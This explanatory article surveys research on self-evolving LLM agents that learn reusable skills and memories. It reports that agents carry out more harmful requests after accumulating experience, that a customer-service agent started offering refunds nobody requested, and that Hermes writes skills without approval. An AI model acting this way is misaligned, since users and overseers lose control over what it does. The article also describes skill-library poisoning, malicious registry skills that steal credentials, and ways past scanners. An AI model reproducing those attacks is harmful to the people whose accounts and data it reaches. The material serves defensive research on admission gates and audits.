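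All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. On average, the agents did something harmful in 13.1% of the final tasks, compared with 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones.

The unsafe step often came with a useful procedure. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent also completed more of the final tasks than it did without a library. A team that judged skills only by task success could therefore easily keep the dangerous ones.

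Half of the learning tasks were malicious, which is far more than most agents would encounter, so 13.1% isn't an estimate of the everyday risk. But the attacker didn't need that many. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm by 19 percentage points, and the next six added only another 6.

### Skills from strangers

A team can also install skills that other people have published, which adds a *supply-chain* problem. One bad package can reach many users, and a good package can rely on others that nobody has reviewed. In February 2026, investigators linked at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, to twelve accounts. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Publishing a skill required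 only a single file and an account more than a week old.

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. They rated 338 (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious, and the largest group was hacking tools openly published as skills. Three of the five authors work for the company that built the scanner, and repeat scans gave the same verdict only 84% of the time. But reviewers read in full 140 of the skills rated harmless and found no missed threats.

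A careless author can also do a lot of damage with a skill when the agent's authority extends beyond the task. Pandey and colleagues rated each skill's *exposure*, which depends on how much of the user's existing access the skill could use. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of malice. The scanner found that the agent had authority beyond the task in 776 skills.

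Such surveys may also miss some of the worst cases. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covered 31,132 skills but left out 7,353 others whose repositories had disappeared. Platforms may have deleted some of those because they were malicious.

Registries can't yet rely on users or scanners to identify unsafe skills. ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, and Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 78% had neither a star nor a comment. The registry's three scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills they all covered. In a small sample labelled by human reviewers, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers had flagged. The reviewers flagged any serious concern, not just malware, which partly explains the low scores. Even a perfect scan of each skill wouldn't be enough, because two skills that are safe separately may be unsafe together (*Scan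 Before You Install*, 2026).

### Drift without an attacker

An agent can also become less safe by learning from ordinary work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents with frozen models gather experience from harmless tasks only and then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests than before on all three benchmarks.

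To check whether longer prompts were to blame, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful requests that agents carried out on BrowserART, a benchmark for web agents:

| Model | Before learning | With stored experience | With equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
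| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length clearly wasn't the main cause. Zhao and colleagues think the agents became readier to act because their experience showed ways to get things done but no examples of refusing. This is plausible, although the control doesn't rule out an effect from simply having an "experience" section in the prompt. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm but made agents refuse some legitimate requests.

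An earlier paper, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), reports a larger change in a coding agent. After the agent accumulated memories, its refusal rate fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The paper also describes a customer-service agent that started offering refunds nobody had asked for.

These results are compatible with the low rate of harm that Mao and colleagues found after harmless training, because Mao and colleagues tested the agents on ordinary tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested them on dangerous requests. Harmless experience seems to cause harm mostly when someone later asks the agent for something it should refuse.

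The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent's edits might keep reducing its safety. A safety check takes time and sometimes stops a task. If the admission gate measures only completed tasks, a version of the install skill without its licence check will score at least as well as the version with it, and may replace it. Small losses can also add up. If each round of edits removed 1% of an agent's remaining safe behaviour, about 40% would be gone after 50 rounds (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). This is only an illustration. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, most of the decline came early, though safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

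The survey's case studies compare two popular agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes regularly reviews its conversations and writes new skills without asking for approval. In the version that Lin and colleagues tested, its security scanner skipped agent-written skills by default. OpenClaw queued proposed skills for the user to approve.

Lin and colleagues gave both agents 40 test cases designed to leave something harmful behind. All 40 persisted in Hermes. They then sent the same cases through Hermes's route for installing outside skills, where the scanner does run, and it stopped only one. OpenClaw held all 40 in its queue. The cases were deliberate attacks, but the open route in Hermes would admit an honest mistake just as easily.

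### Separating proposals from admission

The OpenClaw result supports the principle that whoever proposes an artifact shouldn't also be able to admit it to the library. An agent can write freely to a holding area, while a person or a separate program decides what to admit. Lin and colleagues add that the agent must not be able to edit the gate that controls admission, for the same reason that Skill∞ keeps its scoring out of the agent's reach.

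The queue stopped all 40 cases because nothing entered the library without a click, but the experiment didn't test whether users would have clicked "approve". Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that people stop paying attention to security warnings they see often. Users would probably also stop paying attention to a queue with hundreds of trivial notes.

Approval also has to apply to a fixed text. *Pinning* a dependency means naming one exact version, and a digital signature lets the harness detect any change to a file after approval. Without these, a skill that was safe when approved can later behave differently because its author or a supplier changed something. Neither pinning nor signing can make a bad version safe. In the marketplace scan, 99% of the 2,871 skills with dependencies left at least one unpinned, but the scan didn't measure how much harm pinning would prevent.

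*Least privilege* means giving each artifact only the access it needs. The install skill needs to read the permitted-versions file and run the installer, but it doesn't need the token that publishes releases. The optional "allowed-tools" field in SKILL.md files lists tools that the agent may use without asking, but in at least one major agent it leaves every other tool available. Only 13% of the skills with readable headers used the field, and 59% of those listed less than the skill could do. The harness therefore has to restrict each skill's access.

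Human reviewers can then concentrate on the few artifacts with dangerous combinations of access. In the marketplace scan, half of the skills could probably run shell commands, which is too many to read closely. Only 397 could both reach credentials and send data over the network.

### Guardrail tools that accumulate under audit

A library can also store the agent's defences. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, describe EVOLVE, a system that writes *guardrail tools*, small programs that check whether an agent's planned actions are safe. It works in four stages:

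1. **Generate.** A model reads the user's request and the planned actions, identifies the risk and, if necessary, writes a Python check for it.
2. **Reuse.** Another model searches the library for a similar tool and merges the two if it finds one.
3. **Audit.** The system runs the tool in an isolated environment, and a separate model examines the code and the results for ten common types of security flaw.
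4. **Refine.** A model repairs tools that fail the audit. Only tools that pass can enter the library.

For example, a check that EVOLVE wrote to stop a transfer to an unverified account could later help with other financial requests.

Yang and colleagues tested how well EVOLVE labelled recorded or planned actions as safe or unsafe, using three benchmarks and four models. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe cases caught, on a scale from 0 to 1. EVOLVE scored between 0.86 and 0.92 throughout, while one rival scored 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another.

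The audit was necessary because more than 20% of the new guardrail tools had security flaws themselves. Auditing cut the share of flawed tools from 44.78% to 8.20% on programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% on finance tasks with GPT-4o. But a language model also counted the flawed tools, so the counts before and after auditing could both omit flaws that such models tend to overlook.

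Without the stage that finds and merges old tools, F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.89, but it fell to 0.64 when the system had to choose from a fixed list of risks instead of identifying new ones. Most of the benefit on these benchmarks therefore came from writing a suitable check for each case, and the library may mainly save work.

### What strict gates cost

One objection to these controls is that they slow the agent down. External learning is appealing partly because a correction can take effect within minutes. If every note has to wait for a security review, the developer might as well correct the agent by hand each time.

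Mao and colleagues measured part of this drawback with a system called SafeEvolve. When an agent proposes a skill, one model scores its risk and marks unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow those passages but not add anything. When the agent later searches the library, the system favours useful, low-risk skills, and it retires those that keep leading to harm.

A gentler variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tries each repaired skill on harmless tasks. If the repair has made the skill less useful, the system rejects it and puts the original in a quarantine that it can later reverse. Another version used the same machinery but looked only at usefulness. These are the results in the new session for OpenClaw, from 150 runs per row:

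| Controls | Harmful outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |

The strict version lost a lot of useful work, but the gentler one avoided nearly all of that loss and allowed only two more harmful outcomes. The loss seems to have come mainly from repairs that removed good steps along with bad ones, not from the checking. Checking only for usefulness removed more than half of the harm and raised the completion rate, but it left twice as much harm as SafeEvolve did. None of these controls did much to stop the original malicious requests. Agents still carried out at least 66% of them, compared with 70% without controls.

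So automatic gates don't have to make an agent less useful. But human review takes hours or days, and none of these experiments measured that delay. It makes sense to reserve human review for changes that would give the agent new powers or lead to effects that nobody can undo. An artifact's form is a poor guide to whether it needs review, since the unsafe skills in the experiment by Mao and colleagues were mostly ordinary instruction files.

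For the coding agent, a program could accept a revised install skill once the skill passes its tests in copies of the project, if the revision requires no new access. A skill that uses the publishing token should need a developer's approval even if it passes every test, because other people may install a faulty release before anyone can withdraw it.

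## Whether the policy can be separated from the model

A *policy* can be a set of rules about what an agent is permitted to do, such as rules about who may publish a release. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Someone who hopes that stored artifacts will separate an agent's policy from its model could mean either.

Permission rules are easy to separate from the model if the harness enforces them. Zhou and colleagues describe protocols, which are machine-readable contracts for dealing with tools and other agents, and which can also manage permissions. A hook that blocks plotlib 2.3 will block it whichever model makes the call. The model still chooses what to try next, and that choice belongs to the other kind of policy, which is much harder to separate.

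### A weak claim and a strong claim

The *weak claim* is that changing the library L can change behaviour while the weights W stay fixed. With a for the agent's next action and H for the harness, this means that for some situation x and some pair of libraries,

P(a | x, W, H, L) ≠ P(a | x, W, H, L′)

The *strong claim* is that the library fixes behaviour whichever model runs it. For every situation and any two models,

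P(a | x, W, H, L) = P(a | x, W′, H, L)

If the strong claim were true, a team could replace its model without retesting anything. Most experiments test the intermediate claim that an artifact made with one model also helps another.

The weak claim is easy to confirm. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train one skill file while the model stays frozen. The model attempts a batch of tasks, a second model reads the scored runs and proposes a few edits, and the system keeps the edits only if they raise the score on separate validation tasks. On six benchmarks, the finished skills raised GPT-5.5's average score from 58.8% to 82.3%.

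Their data also count against the strong claim. They gave seven models the same expert-written skill for ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 83.6% to 91.8%, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 73.1% to 56.7%. The other five models also did worse, by 0.8 to 14.9 points. The skill widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini from 10.5 points to 35.1, so it didn't make them behave alike. Equal success rates wouldn't have shown that they did behave alike, since two models can succeed equally often by different routes.

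### One library under several models

A skill that fits its models better might do more to narrow the gaps between them. In *EvoMoSkill*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained libraries that each contain one shared skill, several expert skills for particular kinds of task, and a router that picks at most one expert per task. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote all the text, basing each library on the failures of one frozen model, and edits had to pass tests with that model.

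Feng and colleagues then swapped the libraries among three models. These are the success rates on ALFWorld:

| Library trained for | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 32.1% | 40.3% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.1% | 76.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.9% | 80.6% | 95.5% |

In all 18 transfers, including those on two other benchmarks, the transferred library did better than no skills but 0.7 to 23.2 points worse than the library trained for the model being tested. A team that changes its model can therefore expect an old library of this kind to keep helping, but retraining it would probably help more.

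The table also suggests that the strong claim can be nearly true in some settings. On ALFWorld, the best and worst models were 48.5 points apart without a library and only 5.2 points apart with the library trained for Qwen3-32B. But ALFWorld has few commands and few types of task, so written instructions can cover most of what happens. On SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit real workbooks, the corresponding gap was 47.2 points without a library and 46.8 with one, although the library helped every model.

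### From prose to code

Code should depend less on the model than prose does, because the model doesn't have to interpret it. In *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o turns successful runs into Python functions. One pattern visits a series of places, opens any that are closed, and stops when it finds the target object. Guo and colleagues gave the same functions to six models on ALFWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites.

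| | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the library | 5 | 20 |
| Success without them, lowest to highest model | 54.5–96.3% | 10.1–32.5% |
| Success with them, lowest to highest model | 91.0–99.3% | 18.0–37.0% |
| Turns that called a function (GPT-4o) | 2.6 of 3.2 | 1.0 of 5.1 |

On ALFWorld, the functions handled most of each task, and the six models scored within about eight points of each other. On WebArena, the agent called a function in only about a fifth of its turns. The model handled the rest, and most of the original gap between models remained.

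Part of the convergence on ALFWorld is a ceiling effect, since no model can score above 100%. The experiment also can't show that code caused the convergence. GPT-4o still succeeded on 97.0% of tasks when Guo and colleagues gave it the same procedures as prose, but they didn't test the prose version on the other five models.

A compiled workflow that never calls a model, such as the one that removed songs by release year, is the extreme case. The strong claim is true of it, but only because swapping the model can't change a run that doesn't use one. A team can get closer to the strong claim by moving more decisions into code, but better advice can't make the claim true while a model still makes the decisions.

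### When a transferred skill does harm

All 18 EvoMoSkill transfers helped, but other experiments found exceptions. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts practice tasks and collects what it learns in a wiki. The system drafts skills from the wiki and keeps a new skill only if the validation score improves. Tang and colleagues put the finished skills directly into the prompt, so no model could fail to open them, and averaged the results over three complete training runs.

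Of the 56 transfers between different models, 49 beat having no skills. Four of the other seven lost little more than a point at most. The worst losses came from spreadsheet skills that the system developed with a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B:

| Model running the skills | No skills | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills from Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 23.0% |
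| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

Gemini lost 32 points by following the skills. Tang and colleagues found two causes. The skills required single-line Python commands and certain text-conversion rules, which helped the small model avoid crashes but kept Gemini from writing one complete script. The skills also split diagnosis into many small steps, which could use up Gemini's tool calls before it finished the task.

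The small model did produce useful skills for LiveMathematicianBench, a set of mathematics questions. They raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5% and Gemma's from 33.9% to 73.1%. With skills from its own runs, Gemma reached 56.7%. Tang and colleagues conclude that general procedures transfer between models, but workarounds for one model's weaknesses may not.

A model can also discover a procedure it cannot follow. On OfficeQA, which requires finding answers in long documents, the skills from Qwen-3.5-4B lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised that of Qwen-3.6-27B from 42.1% to 52.9%. The smaller model tended to lose track of the search instructions and return to its usual way of reading.

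### Whose failures, and whose writing

It would be useful to know whether a strong or a weak model produces the better library. The evidence seems to conflict.

In *SkillMentor*, Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small "mentor" model to find the weaknesses of a frozen executor. The mentor invents tasks, compares the executor's results with those of a stronger model, and writes a skill for the task with the largest gap. The skill enters the library only if the executor then does much better on that task.

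They trained a library for each of eight executors and tried every library on every executor, using two benchmarks. All 56 transfers on each benchmark beat having no skills. On AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, the results for the strongest and weakest executors were very different:

| Executor | No skills | Its own library | The seven other libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.0% | 41.0% | 40.3–41.6% |
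| Qwen3.5-0.6B | 13.6% | 24.3% | 14.9–22.5% |

The strongest executor did about equally well with any library, while the weakest clearly needed its own. Bao and colleagues explain that a weak executor fails in more ways, so its library covers more problems. For example, the library for Qwen3.5-4B had 42 skills, compared with 29 for Qwen3.5-9B.

SkillOpt's results suggest the opposite. Yang and colleagues kept the executor fixed and changed the model that wrote the edits. In all four comparisons, GPT-5.5 wrote better skills than the executor wrote for itself. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.5's skill raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from 23.5% to 42.5%, while GPT-5.4-nano's own skill raised it to 35.4%.

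The two findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. SkillOpt varied the author of the skill, and SkillMentor varied the model whose failures the author studied. Together they suggest that a strong author should study a weak model's mistakes. EvoMoSkill, which used the same strong author throughout, gives this some support. When each model used the libraries trained for the other two, the library based on the failures of the weaker of those two did better in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

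WikiSkill's spreadsheet results are the main reason for caution. The smallest model's skills were the worst of the three sets for every executor, including that model itself. Tang and colleagues changed both the model that wrote the skills and the model whose failures they were based on at once, so the two effects can't be separated from the scores. They attribute the result to the skills preserving the small model's quirks. Studying a weak model may therefore uncover more gaps but also produce more workarounds that a strong model doesn't need. Testing each candidate on a strong model as well before admitting it would be a sensible precaution.

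These experiments also differ on which models benefit most. In SkillMentor, weaker executors gained more in relative terms. In WikiSkill, the average gain rose with model size within the Qwen family, from 12.3 points to 17.5 and then 23.9. A small model has more to learn but may be less able to follow what it has stored.

### Changing the harness

A team may also keep its model and change the harness. Yang and colleagues trained skills for GPT-5.5 in one coding harness and used them in another:

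| Benchmark | Trained in | Used in | No skill | Transferred skill | Skill trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Codex | Claude Code | 22.1% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench | Claude Code | Codex | 27.5% | 71.1% | 85.0% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Codex | Claude Code | 40.8% | 42.4% | 56.5% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Claude Code | Codex | 35.2% | 48.0% | 78.4% |

The spreadsheet skills transferred very well. Yang and colleagues think this is because these skills describe how to handle a workbook, such as checking its structure first and writing calculated values rather than formulas into cells. The advice about values would help any agent in any harness, because the scoring program reads the values in the cells, and an agent could not be expected to guess that. The mathematics skills kept much less of their benefit, and almost none in one direction of transfer.

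*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) transferred a harness between models. Its system searches for better ways to assemble the prompt, use tools, order model calls, keep memory and process output, then uses records of earlier runs to adjust the harness to each new task. A harness found with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models on Terminal-Bench, by 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points. The test had only 18 tasks, so each task is worth 5.6 points and the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

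The choice of model still mattered a lot. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 44.4% with the new harness, well below the 72.2% that GPT-5.3-Codex scored without it.

An agent's way of selecting lessons also seems partly portable. In *ExpHarness*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a small trained model that decides how to search a store of lessons for a frozen executor. When they changed the executor, reusing both the lessons and the search model came closer to the results of fresh training than reusing either alone.

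### Moving lessons back into the weights

So far the lessons have stayed outside the model. Some teams now collect lessons quickly in the library, then train them into the model's weights. This is a form of *distillation*, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's output, or its own output when given better instructions.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, did this with an agent that makes pictures. Its harness rewrites each user's request into a better prompt, using skills it has learned from earlier tasks. To move this advantage into the image generator:

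1. The harness runs on a set of training requests and records the prompt behind each picture it selects.
2. A "teacher" copy of the generator receives both the request and the improved prompt.
3. A "student" copy receives only the request. It starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in steps.
4. At each step, training adjusts the student so that its prediction moves closer to what the teacher would predict from the same half-finished picture.

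The student learns to act as if it had the improved prompt. When it worked directly from the request, its average score on four benchmarks rose from 60.52 to 65.09. The new generator with a harness that had no learned skills did slightly better than the old generator with learned skills. Wang and colleagues then emptied the skill library and let the harness learn again, which added 1.83 points.

The reasons for moving the library's guidance into the weights would apply to most agents. A growing library is harder to search, and the agent has to process its guidance again on every request. But only the benefit of better prompts moved into the weights. The harness also checks pictures and chooses among several attempts, which the student model can't learn from prompts.

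An image generator is a much simpler case than an agent that uses tools, because a coding agent would have to absorb a long sequence of decisions instead of one improved prompt. Bao and colleagues describe SKILL0, which applies the same idea to language agents by training an executor with skills available and gradually withdrawing them.

Distillation removes much of what made the library attractive, because nobody can read a lesson in the weights or simply delete it. Wang and colleagues also cleared the records of the runs and insights behind the skills. A company that did the same would lose the readable text of its lessons and their provenance, and it would lose the lessons themselves when it moved to another model.

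A safer procedure would be to archive the library, the training examples and the old weights where the agent can't read them. The team could then rebuild the model without a bad lesson, although this would still take a training run. The team should also distil only general lessons into the model, such as a method for diagnosing failed tests, and keep project-specific rules in files.

### Weights or artifacts

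The choice between the two depends on how a lesson will be used:

| | In the weights | In an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Often extends to related tasks, but training may disturb other abilities | Mostly limited to the cases it describes |
| Cost per use | No extra text to process | The model must process any prose on every run |
| Speed of change | Needs a training run and broad retesting | Needs an edit and a narrower test |
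| Ownership | Usually with the company that holds the model | Usually with the team that keeps the files |

Generalisation is probably the best argument for keeping the policy in the weights. Artifacts carry over to related tasks, but often only a little. A skill that SkillOpt trained on one set of competition mathematics problems improved three models' scores on another set by 1.3 to 3.7 points. The harness that MemoHarness developed on Terminal-Bench improved scores by 3 to 6 points on three of six other benchmarks and made almost no difference on the other three.

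A prose skill can cost little per use. SkillOpt's finished skills for GPT-5.5 were between 379 and 1,995 tokens long. A harness that retrieves a lot of past experience needs far more text. MemoHarness used 14.2 million input tokens on its 18 test tasks, compared with 8.2 million for Codex. It still cost less ($6.89 against $10.28), because most of that text was repeated and the provider charges less for text it has already processed. Without that discount, MemoHarness could easily have cost more.

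Artifacts are quick to edit, but finding the right edit can take a lot of computing. SkillOpt processed between 21 million and 214 million tokens to train each of the six skills, and kept only one to four edits per skill. A developer who already knows the rule can write it down in a minute. If nobody knows what is going wrong, improving a text file may take a long search, just as improving weights does.

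Whether a team owns its model may by itself decide whether the policy is kept separate. Feng, Ye and colleagues point out that many capable models are too large or too inaccessible for their users to retrain, and that training may need repeating whenever a better model comes out. A team that rents its model can still keep its own skills and test them with the next one. Others can also easily copy the skill files, which is a drawback if they contain valuable expertise.

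### Old artifacts under better models

A better model could make an old artifact unnecessary by doing the task well without it. This seems to have happened with Gemini-3.5-Flash on ALFWorld. Gemini passed every validation task without help, so WikiSkill wrote no skills for it. Skills from the two Qwen models raised its test score only from 85.9% to about 87%.

Other artifacts become more useful. The expert-written skills in the SkillOpt experiments stayed the same while the models changed, so they give a rough idea of how a fixed file fares with successive models. The figures below are the changes in score, in percentage points, compared with no skill:

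| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | +3.9 | +3.2 | +4.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | +10.0 | +17.9 | +31.1 |
| OfficeQA | +20.3 | +9.3 | +33.8 |
| DocVQA | +15.9 | +10.9 | +11.3 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | +2.4 | +4.8 | +0.8 |
| ALFWorld | −12.0 | −0.8 | +8.2 |
| Average | +6.8 | +7.6 | +14.9 |

The average benefit roughly doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and the ALFWorld skill went from harmful to helpful. The newest model was probably better at following the instructions. It also had plenty of room to improve, since without a skill it scored only 33.1% on OfficeQA, less than GPT-5.4. The trend covers three models from one company and may not continue.

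The clearest sign that an old artifact can harm a better model is still Gemini's loss of 32 points on spreadsheets. Tang and colleagues swapped skills between current models of different sizes and did not follow one library through several upgrades, so we can't tell from their study how often upgrades cause such losses. But the mechanism would be the same if a team replaced a weaker model and kept a skill full of workarounds from it.

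An artifact's content is therefore a better guide than its age to whether it still applies to a new model. A new model gives no reason to doubt a rule about which version of plotlib a project permits, because the rule depends on the project. But a note telling the agent to keep its Python commands to one line may be needed only for a particular model, so the team should record which model needed it and try the next model without it.
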